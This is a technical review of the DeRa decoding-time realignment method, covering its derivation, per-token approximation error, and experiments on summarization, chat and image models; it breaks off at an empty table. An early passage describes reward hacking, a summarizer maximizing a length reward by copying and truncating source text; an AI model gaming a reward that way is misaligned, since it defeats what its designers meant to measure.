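# The experiments in the DeRa paper: reward, closeness to the reference model, and the match with retrained models

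## What DeRa computes and what the paper claims for it

Decoding-time realignment, or DeRa, generates text by combining two versions of a language model, one from before alignment training and one from after it. A single number, λ, sets how much weight each version gets. The aim is to imitate, without further training, the model that stronger or weaker alignment training would have produced. Liu, Guo and colleagues introduced the method in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* in February 2024 and presented it later that year at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Vienna. Tianlin Liu, of the University of Basel, did the work as an intern at Google DeepMind. Most of the nine co-authors worked there or at Google Research.

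A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it produces a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a large body of text, and then usually fine-tune it on example answers. The fine-tuned model is the reference model. Alignment training turns the reference model into the aligned model by pushing it towards answers that score well on a reward, which is typically a second model's prediction of what people would prefer.

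A model trained hard on a reward can drift towards answers that score high but fail at what the reward's designers wanted to measure, which is called reward hacking. Liu and colleagues give the example of a summarizer whose reward depends only on length, which can get the top reward by copying the source text and cutting it off at the right point. To limit this drift, developers subtract a penalty for departing from the reference model. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, multiplied by a weight β, the regularization strength. The larger β is, the closer the aligned model stays to the reference model and the less alignment can change it to increase the reward.

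Nobody knows the right β in advance. In a 2020 summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues, which the DeRa paper cites, human raters liked the summaries more at first as the model moved away from its reference, and then less. The usual way to find the turning point is to train one model per value of β and compare them, which takes a lot of compute when the model is large. DeRa is meant to get the same information from one trained model.

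### Why one aligned model is enough in theory

Write y for a complete response to some prompt, r(y) for its reward and π₀(y) for its probability under the reference model. Alignment training looks for the distribution π that maximizes

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E is the average over responses drawn from π. If π may be any distribution over responses whatever, this problem has an exact solution, which was standard before the DeRa paper:

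π(y; β) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z(β).

Z(β) is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) includes a proof that no other distribution does as well. The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for a response by a factor that grows with the reward. Halving β squares this factor, which DeRa relies on.

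Suppose we have the optimum at β and want the optimum at β/λ. By the same formula, the one we want is proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(λ · r(y)/β) = π₀(y) · [exp(r(y)/β)]^λ.

The reward still appears here, but the optimum at β already carries it. Rearranging the closed form gives

exp(r(y)/β) = Z(β) · π(y; β) / π₀(y).

Substitute this into the line above. The factor Z(β)^λ is the same for every response, so it cancels when we normalize, and what remains is

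π(y; β/λ) ∝ π₀(y) · [π(y; β)/π₀(y)]^λ = π₀(y)^(1−λ) · π(y; β)^λ.

This is a geometric mixture, a product of the two models' probabilities raised to powers that add up to one. The reward does not appear in it, so the reference model and the optimum at one β determine the optimum at every other β.

At λ = 0 the mixture is the reference model, and at λ = 1 it is the aligned model. Values in between interpolate between the two. If the aligned model was trained at β = 0.1, λ = 0.5 approximates training at β = 0.2. Values above 1 extrapolate to a weaker penalty than the aligned model was trained with, so λ = 10 approximates training at β = 0.01. The formula still holds, but the exponent on the reference model's probability is now negative, so the mixture divides by a power of that probability. At λ = 10, a token with probability 0.0001 under the reference model and 0.001 under the aligned model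 gets a weight of 0.0001 × 10¹⁰, or a million, while a token to which both models give probability 0.9 keeps a weight of 0.9. A small and perhaps accidental difference between the models on a rare token then decides the output. Liu and colleagues went up to λ = 10 in their summarization experiments, and describe the values above 1 as a stress test.

### From whole responses to single tokens

Nobody can sample from this mixture directly. Its normalizing constant is a sum over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more than 10⁴⁵⁰ responses of a hundred tokens. DeRa therefore applies the same mixture to the next token only, and does so afresh at each step. The constant is then a sum over the vocabulary, which is easy. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, and the rule becomes

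next-token probabilities = softmax[λ · aligned logits + (1 − λ) · reference logits].

The sampler draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs both models again, which takes about twice the computation of ordinary decoding. The realigned model is the distribution over responses that this loop produces. The paper proves that the softmax rule is equivalent to taking a geometric mixture of the two models' next-token probabilities, but the loop generally doesn't sample from the geometric mixture of their probabilities over whole responses.

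The smallest case that shows the difference has two tokens, a and b, and responses two tokens long. Let the reference model make aa, ab, ba and bb equally likely, and let exp(r/β) be 9, 1, 4 and 4 respectively. These factors add up to 18, so the optimum at β gives the four responses probabilities of 9/18, 1/18, 4/18 and 4/18. Assume training has reached this optimum exactly.

| Response | exp(r/β) | Aligned model (λ = 1) | Exact, λ = 0.5 | DeRa, λ = 0.5 | Exact, λ = 2 | DeRa, λ = 2 |
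|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 9 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.396 | 0.711 | 0.602 |
| ab | 1 | 0.056 | 0.125 | 0.132 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| ba | 4 | 0.222 | 0.250 | 0.236 | 0.140 | 0.195 |
| bb | 4 | 0.222 | 0.250 | 0.236 | 0.140 | 0.195 |

For λ = 2, the exact answer comes from squaring the factors to get 81, 1, 16 and 16, which add up to 114, so aa has probability 81/114 = 0.711. DeRa works one token at a time. The aligned model starts with a with probability 10/18 and with b with probability 8/18. The reference model gives both tokens equal probability, so it doesn't affect the result, and DeRa picks a with probability 100/(100 + 64) = 0.610. After a, the aligned model's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.988 and 0.012 when squared and normalized. DeRa's probability for aa is the product of the two steps, 0.602.

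The second step is correct, since the exact mixture also gives 0.988 once the first token is a. All of the error is in the first token, where the correct probability of a was 0.719. Starting with a leads to a factor of 9 or 1, while starting with b always leads to a factor of 4. At λ = 1 the first token depends on the average factor, which is 5 for a and 4 for b, so a is slightly more likely. At λ = 2 it should depend on the average of the squared factors, which is 41 for a and 16 for b, so a should be much more likely. DeRa squares the averages instead and gets 25 and 16, which makes the probability of a too low. At λ = 0.5 DeRa makes it too high, because the average square roots are equal and the two tokens should be equally likely, but DeRa still favors a. Normalizing one token at a time leaves out the effect of λ on the value of later tokens.

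The same thing happens with real vocabularies. In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the exact optimum in next-token form as the reference model's probability for a token times the average of exp(r/β) over the ways the reference model might continue from it. At strength β/λ, the exact optimum requires the average of the λ-th powers of exp(r/β), but DeRa uses the λ-th power of the average. It therefore undervalues tokens whose continuations vary a lot in reward when λ is above 1, and overvalues them when λ is below 1. Zhou and colleagues' method can compute the right average at any strength, but it requires training another network to predict the whole distribution of eventual rewards.

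Because the reference model in the example is uniform, DeRa there reduces to ordinary sampling at temperature 1/λ. Karan and Du (2025) proved in *Reasoning with Sampling* that temperature sampling is not equivalent to raising the probabilities of whole responses to a power. They call the idea that the two are equivalent a common misconception, and in their two-token example the procedures disagree about which first token is likelier. Tomihari and Sato derived a formula for the discrepancy between any pair of candidate tokens, which depends on how much more spread out the continuations of one are than those of the other. The formula gives the error in the table exactly. At λ = 2, the true odds of a over b are 1.64 times the odds DeRa uses. They conclude that no low-compute adjustment of next-token probabilities can correct the discrepancy in general, because the missing information lies in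 tokens the model has not yet written.

### Two sources of error

The best measurement so far of how much this matters for an actual language model is reassuring. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) combines several models, each trained on a different reward, with the same token-by-token rule. It also derives the exact correction that turns samples from the token-level rule into samples from the whole-response mixture, which is the theoretically correct one, and applies it in six settings with a model of 0.6 billion parameters and responses of 96 tokens. The two distributions differed by a KL divergence of between 0.62 and 2.72 nats per response, and the difference grew with the number of models combined and with the counterpart of λ. The average reward changed by at most 0.03 standard deviations. In all six settings, the token-level rule was closer than the whole-response mixture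 to the model actually trained on the combined reward. These results suggest that the per-token step may be the smaller worry at moderate settings, but they are weak evidence about λ = 10, because the responses were short and the counterpart of λ was at most 2.

The exact formula could do worse than its approximation because its inputs are not exact. The derivation assumes that π(y; β) is the true optimum over all distributions, but DeRa uses a neural network that training has only brought near that optimum. This second source of error would remain even if sampling from the whole-response mixture took no computation.

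Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It derives its loss from the closed form above, so it assumes that the model can represent any distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example of what can go wrong when the model can't. Three responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the model has one adjustable number, θ, which sets their logits to θ, −θ and 0. If most of the comparisons in the data are between the first response and the third, DPO raises θ to rank the first above the third. This also lowers the probability of the second response, which has the highest reward, and the average reward ends up lower than before training.

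Reinforcement learning can fail to optimize the intended objective because of how the KL penalty is estimated. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) found that several common ways of estimating the KL term during training give biased gradients, including the one GRPO uses. The DeRa paper's policy-gradient formula subtracts the penalty from the reward, which Shah and colleagues found to be unbiased when combined with the simplest estimator. Their warning therefore applies more to using DeRa on GRPO-trained models than to the original DeRa experiments.

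The proof in the DeRa paper covers neither source of error, because it concerns exact optima and whole responses. Tests of the method compare it with a model retrained at strength β/λ, which also misses the true optimum. In the three-response example, the DPO loss depends on θ only through the product βθ, so retraining at β/λ multiplies θ by λ. DeRa does the same by scaling the logits. The realigned and retrained models agree perfectly, and both move further from the best answer as λ grows. Close agreement with retrained models would therefore show that DeRa is a good substitute for retraining, but one that reproduces training's errors.

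### What the paper claims

Liu and colleagues list three contributions: the proof, the sampling method, and experiments showing that the method is useful. The first two hold up as stated, since the paper calls DeRa an approximation throughout. The third depends on the experimental evidence and contains three separate claims.

The DeRa paper makes three claims. The first is that λ controls the degree of alignment, so a user can move smoothly from the reference model's behaviour to the aligned model's and some way beyond. Checking this requires no retrained model. The second is that a realigned model "behaves very similarly to a model retrained from scratch" at the corresponding strength, whether the model was aligned by reinforcement learning or DPO. The third is that a sweep over λ finds good values of β without retraining at each one, after which a user can keep sampling with DeRa or retrain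 at the few promising values.

The DeRa paper states the second claim more cautiously in describing its set-up. It predicts that realigned and retrained models will show a "significant correlation in their task performance", but not a perfect match. That could be enough for choosing β. If the two models' scores rise and fall together, the best λ indicates the best β even when the models write different text. Correlation alone would not justify the stronger wording, because two models can earn similar scores from a judge with quite different answers.

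## Tests against retrained models on summarization

Liu and colleagues compared DeRa with models retrained at a range of regularization strengths on two summarization tasks. The first is a toy task whose reward depends only on the length of the summary, while the second, more realistic task uses a reward model that predicts which summary people would prefer. Both tests start from an aligned model trained at β = 0.1, so DeRa at a given λ is compared with a model retrained at β = 0.1/λ. The paper plots the results without giving the underlying numbers, so readers can see the direction of the trends and roughly how closely DeRa matches the retrained models, but not the exact gaps.

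### A reward that depends only on length

The toy task uses T5-small, the smallest of Google's T5 text-to-text models. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it for 15,000 steps on XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries, to get the reference model. The reward is 0 for a summary of length 40 to 50 (presumably in tokens) and −1 for any other. They then trained the aligned model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and varied λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2. DeRa automatically matches the retrained models at λ = 0 and λ = 1, so only the other nine values test the match.

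The average reward rose with λ for both DeRa and the retrained models, and stayed comparable between them. Their distributions of summary length also looked alike at each λ. Comparing length distributions is a stricter check than comparing average rewards, since two models could get the same average reward while one writes summaries that are too short and the other too long.

The reward in this test is known, and a few lines of code can score every summary without error. Any gap between DeRa and retraining therefore comes from the sampling method, the training or chance. With a learned reward model, the model's mistakes would be mixed with those of the method being tested.

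It also makes the theoretical optimum easy to calculate, although the paper doesn't do so. By the closed-form solution, training at strength β should multiply the odds of a summary landing in the rewarded range by exp(1/β). Suppose the reference model lands there 10% of the time for some article. The exact optimum would then look like this:

| λ | β/λ | Share of summaries in range | KL divergence from the reference model (nats) |
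|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 10% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 86% | 1.58 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 |
| 2 | 0.05 | over 99.99% | 2.30 |

In theory, almost all of the gain comes before λ = 1, because the optimum at β = 0.1 would hit the range more than 99% of the time even if the reference model hit it only 1% of the time. Liu and colleagues report that reward increases consistently over the whole sweep. If a noticeable part of that increase came above λ = 1, PPO must have stopped well short of the optimum, and the agreement there is between DeRa and imperfectly trained models. Practitioners still need that agreement, but it is not evidence for the theory.

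The researchers also had PaLM 2, a large Google language model, compare the summaries with those of the reference model. The win rate fell as λ rose, again for both DeRa and the retrained models. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the reward being a poor proxy for quality. However, the exact optimum would not make truncated copies of the article more likely relative to good summaries of the same length, because it multiplies the probability of every summary in the length range by the same factor. Either the reference model's summaries of that length are worse than its usual ones, or PPO moved the model away from the optimum in a way that hurt quality, and the plot doesn't show which.

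Whatever the cause, DeRa reproduced the decline. This matters for tuning, because a substitute that showed only the rising reward would be misleading.

The toy task is probably easy for DeRa's token-by-token rule, which makes errors when some tokens' continuations vary more in reward than others'. Most early words in a summary are poor predictors of its final length, so their continuations should have similar spreads of reward, and the errors should be small until the model reaches a point where the summary could end. The errors may be larger with rewards for content.

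### Reddit TL;DR with a learned reward

The second task uses Reddit posts and human comparisons of their summaries, both from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). Liu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-Large (roughly 0.8 billion parameters) to summarize the posts and trained a second T5-Large on the comparisons as the reward model. They then aligned the summarizer with policy gradient, the basic reinforcement learning method that PPO refines. They tested λ values of 0.5, 2/3, 1, 2, 5 and 10, corresponding to strengths of 0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01.

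For each comparison, PaLM 2 saw 1,000 posts from the test set with one summary from each of two models, and picked the better summary. Liu and colleagues made three kinds of comparison:

- DeRa and the retrained models, each against the reference model;
- DeRa and the retrained models, each against the aligned model trained at β = 0.1;
- DeRa directly against the retrained model at the same strength.

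The comparison with the reference model is the least sensitive, because almost any aligned model may win it. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) used nearly the same set-up with a larger reward model, and its conventionally aligned summarizer beat the reference model 99% of the time with PaLM 2 as judge. When win rates are that high, models of different quality can look the same. The comparison with the aligned model leaves more room for differences to appear, and it also shows whether some other strength would have been better than 0.1.

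DeRa's win rate against the aligned model rose above one half at settings with λ greater than 1, and models retrained at the weaker penalties confirmed the improvement. The original penalty of 0.1 had therefore been too strong. Munos and colleagues had reached a similar result by training models at 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. They chose 0.05 for their main comparisons, the strength that DeRa imitates at λ = 2. Their study is useful outside support, although two of the DeRa paper's co-authors, Michal Valko and Daniele Calandriello, had worked on it and were probably not surprised by the direction of DeRa's result.

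Liu and colleagues conclude that DeRa and the retrained models "generally agree well", and that the agreement persists above λ = 1. They report no correlation coefficient. With λ = 1 excluded, only five points would be available to calculate one, and only two of those lie between the reference model and the aligned model.

The direct comparison is the experiment's closest test of whether the two models behave alike. But a win rate of one half means only that the judge has no overall preference, and the summaries could still differ.

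Some of the apparent agreement could also be noise. Munos and colleagues calculate a 95% margin of error of up to 3.2 percentage points for a win rate based on 1,000 comparisons. The margin for the difference between two such win rates is about 4.4 points if the errors are independent. Differences between training runs add further variation. The natural test for a method that claims to replace retraining is whether it differs from a retrained model by more than two retrained models differ from each other. The DeRa paper reports no repeated runs at the same β, so readers cannot make this comparison.

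The judge adds uncertainty because its choice may depend on the order of the two summaries. When *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) tested the large version of PaLM 2 on summaries, the model chose the same position in 18% of cases after the order was reversed, nearly always the first. Liu and colleagues randomized the order, which keeps this bias from favoring either model but makes the results of the affected comparisons random. If 18% of results were random and one model won 70% of the rest, its measured win rate would be 66%. This effect moves all win rates towards 50% and so shrinks any measured difference between DeRa and retraining.

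People did not rate any of the summaries either, although human ratings were central to Stiennon and colleagues' study. Model judges are an imperfect replacement. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), which included TL;DR among its datasets, reports that a model agreed with human preferences 63% of the time when the option people preferred came first and 69% when it came second. A bias that applied to both DeRa and retraining would do little harm to a comparison between them. It could do more harm to the choice of β, since the strength that PaLM 2 rates highest may not be the one people would choose.

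### The repeat with DPO

Liu and colleagues repeated the summarization test with DPO instead of policy gradient, keeping β at 0.1 and training for 20,000 steps. This time the aligned model was too weakly regularized, and DeRa did better with λ below 1. The retrained models' performance followed the same pattern.

This reversal is some of the best evidence in the paper that DeRa reproduces the effect of changing β. Whether weaker or stronger regularization worked better depended on the training method, and DeRa's results followed the same pattern. In the policy gradient experiment, raising λ above 1 improved the summaries, but possibly for reasons unrelated to β. For example, extrapolation tends to make a model's choices more predictable, and a judge may prefer that. If that were the only reason, a larger λ should have helped under DPO too, and it did not. The DPO test is less complete, however,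 because it doesn't directly compare DeRa with the retrained models.

Later work is consistent with the finding that a stronger penalty helped under DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimization, where further optimization makes the results worse, in DPO and two related methods at model sizes from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. The opposite conclusions about β = 0.1 also show that the same value can have quite different effects under two training methods, so a good β found for one can't be carried over to the other.

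### Do the models still agree above λ = 1?

The main text of the DeRa paper describes high agreement between the realigned and retrained models that persists above λ = 1. An appendix reports a gap that grows with λ, and explains that above 1 the realigned model "fails to be a good approximator". Both statements concern the summarization task but are based on different measures.

The appendix uses pairwise accuracy, which doesn't require the model to generate anything. It starts from pairs of existing summaries of the same post x, where people preferred one (y_w) to the other (y_l). The model gets a pair right if

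log π(y_w | x) / |y_w| > log π(y_l | x) / |y_l|,

where |y| is the number of tokens. In words, the preferred summary must have the higher average log-probability per token. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs for which this holds. DeRa and the retrained models had similar accuracy at small λ and drifted apart as λ grew.

Both results can hold because a win rate depends on what a model usually writes, while pairwise accuracy depends on the probabilities it gives to texts it might almost never write. Suppose that at some point in a summary the retrained model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.98, 0.019 and 0.001, and DeRa gives them 0.98, 0.001 and 0.019. Both models choose the first token 98% of the time, so a judge reading their summaries would rarely notice a difference. But if two existing summaries differ only at that point, where one has the second token and the other has the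 third, the models rank them in opposite orders.

Extrapolation makes this kind of error more likely, because it magnifies small differences between the reference and aligned models on rare tokens. The appendix calls the gap expected because λ > 1 is extrapolation, but the exact formula for whole responses also holds there. What gets worse is the effect of imperfect training and of working one token at a time. (Image models have a further problem, since according to *DeRaDiff* (2026) extrapolation can leave the mixture without a valid covariance matrix.)

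Other research gives reasons to be cautious about pairwise accuracy. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tracked a 2.8-billion-parameter model during DPO training, measuring its win rate and how often it ranked human-labeled pairs correctly. Both rose together while the model was close to its reference. Further away, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. They also warn that dividing by length, as Liu and colleagues do, may produce a measure with little practical meaning, because nobody knows how to sample from length-normalized probabilities. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) objects more generally that such accuracies ignore how likely the model is to produce the texts being compared.

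The win rates are still a reasonable guide to which β gives the best summaries, but the appendix counts against the broader claim that a realigned model behaves very similarly to a retrained one. Above λ = 1, the two assign noticeably different probabilities to the same text, which matters to anyone who uses the model to score or rank answers. The good win rates above λ = 1 also may not carry over to other models. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that DeRa at λ = 2 improved on ordinary DPO for chat models of 7 and 8 billion parameters but did worse on most tests for models of 1.5 and 3 billion.

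### Regularization strength is not distance

Liu and colleagues introduce DeRa by asking whether one can study the trade-off between reward and KL divergence without retraining, but their experiments don't quite measure that trade-off. They plot reward on the toy task and judged quality on the TL;DR task against λ, the nominal strength, and don't report in the text or captions how far any model moved from the reference.

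How far a model moves from the reference model at a given β depends on the reward and the training. In the table for the length task, halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 nearly quadruples the KL divergence, but halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 leaves it almost unchanged. In practice, two models at the same nominal strength can also end up at different distances from the reference. If DeRa at λ = 5 matched the retrained model's win rate but had moved twice as far, it would be the worse model under the training objective. Readers could not detect this from the published plots.

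Distance also matters for finding the best setting. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), true quality starts to fall at a particular KL divergence, which depends on how many human comparisons the reward model was trained on. If DeRa and retraining reach that divergence at different values of λ, a sweep with DeRa will give the wrong β for retraining. The similar win rates suggest that this didn't happen on TL;DR, at least not badly, but six settings between 0.5 and 10 can locate a peak only roughly.

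Other researchers routinely measure the distance from the reference model. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the penalty on the same TL;DR task, plotted reward against the KL divergence at the end of training, and found that two algorithms achieved nearly the same trade-off. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) did the same for several methods on three datasets, and *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) did so for DPO at four values of β.

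Measuring the KL divergence from the reference model would take almost no extra computation for DeRa. The log-ratio between the realigned model and the reference model at each token is λ · (log π_β − log π₀) − log Z, where π₀ and π_β are the next-token probabilities under the reference and aligned models, and Z makes the realigned probabilities add up to one. The sampler already computes every term in this formula. Adding up the log-ratios over each generated summary and averaging the totals across summaries gives an estimate of the divergence. For a retrained model, the estimate takes one extra pass of the reference model over the summaries.

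## Using DeRa to choose a regularization strength

On the TL;DR task, a sweep over λ correctly indicated whether the penalty should be weaker or stronger. Liu and colleagues could confirm this because they had also trained a model at every strength. A developer who uses DeRa in practice starts with no such models and follows this procedure:

1. Train one aligned model at a plausible β.
2. Generate answers to a set of validation prompts at several values of λ.
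3. Score the answers and pick the most promising values of λ.
4. Either keep sampling with DeRa at the best λ, or retrain at β/λ for the promising values only.

### What the search costs

The sweep takes little compute compared with training. Trying ten values of λ on 160 questions means generating 1,600 answers. Running two models doubles the memory and decoding time, which is a minor burden for 1,600 answers but a major one for a chatbot with millions of users. This is the main reason to retrain after the sweep.

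Instead of mixing logits, one can average the two models' weights, which takes less compute because only one model has to run. Each parameter of the averaged model is λ times the aligned model's value plus (1 − λ) times the reference model's value. Liu and colleagues tried this on a chat model, and it scored worse than mixing logits. The theory behind DeRa gives no reason to expect weight averaging to do as well, because a network's outputs are not a linear function of its weights, so the averaged model may be far from the geometric mixture.

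*Diffusion Blend* (2025) found that mixing the outputs of two image models raised reward much more than averaging their weights. The experiment gave equal weight to a model aligned to follow prompts and a model aligned to make attractive pictures. Mixing outputs raised the average of the two rewards by 0.42 over the unaligned model, while averaging weights raised it by about 0.1. Mixing outputs took 11.1 seconds per image, compared with 5.5 for averaging weights.

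*DeRaDiff*, which applies DeRa's idea to image models, gives the saving in training compute as 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of strengths a developer would otherwise train. This counts only the first training run. If the developer then retrains at k promising strengths, the saving is 1 − (k + 1)/N. One retraining reduces it from 67% to 33% for three strengths, from 80% to 60% for five, and from 90% to 80% for ten. With three strengths and two retrainings, there is no saving. Each alignment run in the *DeRaDiff* experiments took 336 GPU hours, so one run and one retraining would take 672 hours, compared with 2,016 for a sweep over six strengths.

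Skipping the retraining at first saves more GPU time than running two models adds, but the added time grows with use. If the second model added six seconds of GPU time per image, the total added would pass 336 hours after about 200,000 images.

Zhu and colleagues avoid this extra computation by training a single model to reproduce DeRa's next-token probabilities. After 200 training steps with λ = 2, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model used 42% fewer tokens than the reference model on three mathematics benchmarks and solved more problems on each.

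### Zephyr-7b: a sweep and one retraining

Liu and colleagues applied the procedure to Zephyr-7b, an open-weight chat model based on Mistral 7B. Its developers aligned it with DPO at β = 0.1 and published both the reference model and the aligned model, so step 1 was already done. Liu and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2 and tested each setting on MT-Bench, a set of 160 questions in eight subject areas, with GPT-4 scoring the answers from 1 to 10.

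The MT-Bench score peaked near λ = 1, which suggested that changing β would bring little improvement. Liu and colleagues nevertheless chose λ = 0.5, a value between two they had tried. Scores were still close to the peak there, and they expected a stronger penalty to help with mathematics, because alignment training often lowers scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. They retrained Zephyr at β = 0.2 and compared it with the published models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages GSM8K and five other tests.

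| Model | MT-Bench | GSM8K | Mean of the other five tests | Leaderboard average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | not listed | 36.47 | 64.45 | 59.78 |
| Aligned model, β = 0.1 | 7.37 | 12.74 | 68.53 | 59.23 |
| Retrained model, β = 0.2 | 7.23 | 30.02 | 67.85 | 61.55 |

GSM8K accounts for the whole gain in the leaderboard average. The retrained model did slightly worse than the original on the other five tests taken together. Its largest loss was on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where the score fell from 57.45 to 54.72. Retraining may still be worthwhile, because the original alignment had lowered Zephyr's GSM8K score by almost two thirds, enough to put its leaderboard average below the reference model's. Retraining recovered nearly three quarters of the lost points and kept over 80% of the original alignment's improvement on the other tests.

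DeRa accounts for only part of this success. The sweep suggested that a stronger penalty would lower the MT-Bench score only slightly, and the retrained model confirmed this. But the researchers chose a stronger penalty because of a prior belief about mathematics. They report no DeRa scores on GSM8K, although such a run would have taken little compute and would have tested whether DeRa can find this kind of trade-off.

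The retraining was also a single run, and Liu and colleagues report no control run of their own at β = 0.1. The effect of β therefore can't be separated from the effects of any other differences between their training and that of Zephyr's developers. A jump of 17 points on GSM8K is probably too large to be an accident of training, but the exact size of β's effect is uncertain.

Zhu and colleagues did sweep λ on GSM8K, using a close relative of DeRa. Their method adds one trainable layer to a frozen reference model and uses DeRa's formula to mix the logits computed with and without that layer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the GSM8K score fell steadily, from 82.2 at λ = 0 to 77.8 at 0.5, 72.7 at 1 and 65.5 at 2. Liu and colleagues expected this pattern for Zephyr. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, the score rose from 57.0 at λ = 0 to 60.7 at λ = 1 before falling to 54.7 at λ = 2. A developer who assumed that a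 stronger penalty protects mathematical ability would have been right about Qwen but wrong about Llama, and could have discovered this by sweeping λ on the task itself.

The best λ can also vary within one benchmark. MT-Bench questions come in two turns, and with the same Qwen model, the first-turn score was highest at λ = 2 and the second-turn score at λ = 0.5. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the preference data, which contained only single-turn conversations. Using λ = 2 for the first turn and 0.3 for the second raised the second-turn score from 5.58 to 7.71. Mixing at decoding time makes it easy to switch λ between turns, whereas retraining would require a separate model for each value.

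### When DeRa and retraining come apart

Zhu and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) ran experiments with DeRa itself that provide evidence on whether a strength that works well under DeRa also works well after retraining. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on example conversations, aligned them with DPO, and then ran DeRa at λ = 2. All models answered by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and Qwen2.5-72B judged the answers.

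DeRa helped the larger models and mostly hurt the smaller ones. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers, rose from 20.2% to 28.6% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 25.2% to 36.5% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Of the smaller models, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored lower on every measure, and Llama 3.2 3B scored lower on all but Arena-Hard, where its win rate rose from 11.6% to 19.8%.

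One pair of figures in the small-model results may be a copying error. The two models have identical DeRa scores on AlpacaEval 2, with an adjusted win rate of 4.50% and a raw win rate of 4.97%. Two different models are unlikely to match to the second decimal on both measures.

In a separate test of training settings, Zhu and colleagues also retrained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO at half the original β, the strength that DeRa approximates at λ = 2. They don't compare the retrained model's results with DeRa's, but doing so tests DeRa directly against retraining.

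| Qwen2.5-7B | Nominal β | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DPO | 0.01 | 25.20 | 20.92 | 45.50 | 8.21 |
| Retrained DPO | 0.005 | 26.94 | 22.30 | 46.70 | 8.45 |
| DeRa, λ = 2 | 0.005 | 36.53 | 34.73 | 58.00 | 8.59 |

DeRa correctly predicted that halving β would help, and retraining with the smaller β improved every measure. But the adjusted win rate rose by 11.3 points with DeRa and only 1.7 with retraining, so a developer who retrained to avoid running two models would have lost most of the improvement. DeRa performed better than retraining here but was a poor guide to how well the retrained model would do. The figures come from single training runs and one judge, though noise alone is unlikely to explain gaps of about 10 points on three of the four measures.

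A likely explanation is that training stopped long before the optimum. At λ = 2, DeRa doubles the differences between the aligned and reference models' logits. Retraining at half the β has the same effect only if it runs to the optimum, and Zhu and colleagues trained for one pass over the data. The DPO loss depends on β times a log-ratio gap, which measures how far training has shifted probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one. At β = 0.01, this gap has to reach 100 nats before the product reaches 1 and the loss starts to level off noticeably. Until then, β mainly scales the gradient, and common optimizers such as Adam largely cancel that scaling. Two short runs at 0.01 and 0.005 would therefore produce nearly the same model. The DeRa paper's DPO experiments used β = 0.1, so a gap of 10 nats was enough. This may be why DeRa matched retraining more closely there.

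In the same set of training runs, raising the learning rate tenfold cut the adjusted win rate from 25.2% to 12.1% at β = 0.01, and from 26.9% to 6.1% at β = 0.005. The learning rate therefore mattered far more than β, and halving β helped only at the lower learning rate. DeRa can't vary the learning rate, so a developer who starts from a badly trained model may find the best λ for that model and still miss the much better model that another learning rate would have produced.

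### Tests on image models

The most extensive comparison with retrained models comes from image generation. *DeRaDiff*, by researchers at the National University of Singapore, appeared at ICLR 2026. It applies the geometric mixture to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps. At each step, a model predicts a Gaussian distribution for the slightly cleaner image. If the reference and aligned models' Gaussians have the same variance, their geometric mixture is another Gaussian with that variance, and its mean is

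(1 − λ) · reference mean + λ · aligned mean.

As in language models, mixing at each step only approximates the mixture over finished outputs. The invalid variance that *DeRaDiff* warns of above λ = 1 can occur only if the two models' variances differ. The paper's main derivation assumes a shared noise schedule, which keeps the variance the same at every λ. In that case, errors above λ = 1 probably come from imperfect training and from mixing one step at a time, both of which also affect language models.

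The researchers aligned SDXL, a widely used open image model, with a version of DPO at six regularization strengths (β) from 500 to 10,000. They then used each model to imitate the others and scored images for 500 prompts with PickScore and HPS v2, which predict which images people would prefer, and CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. The results below start from the model trained at β = 2000.

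| Target β | λ | PickScore, trained | PickScore, mixture | HPS v2, trained | HPS v2, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
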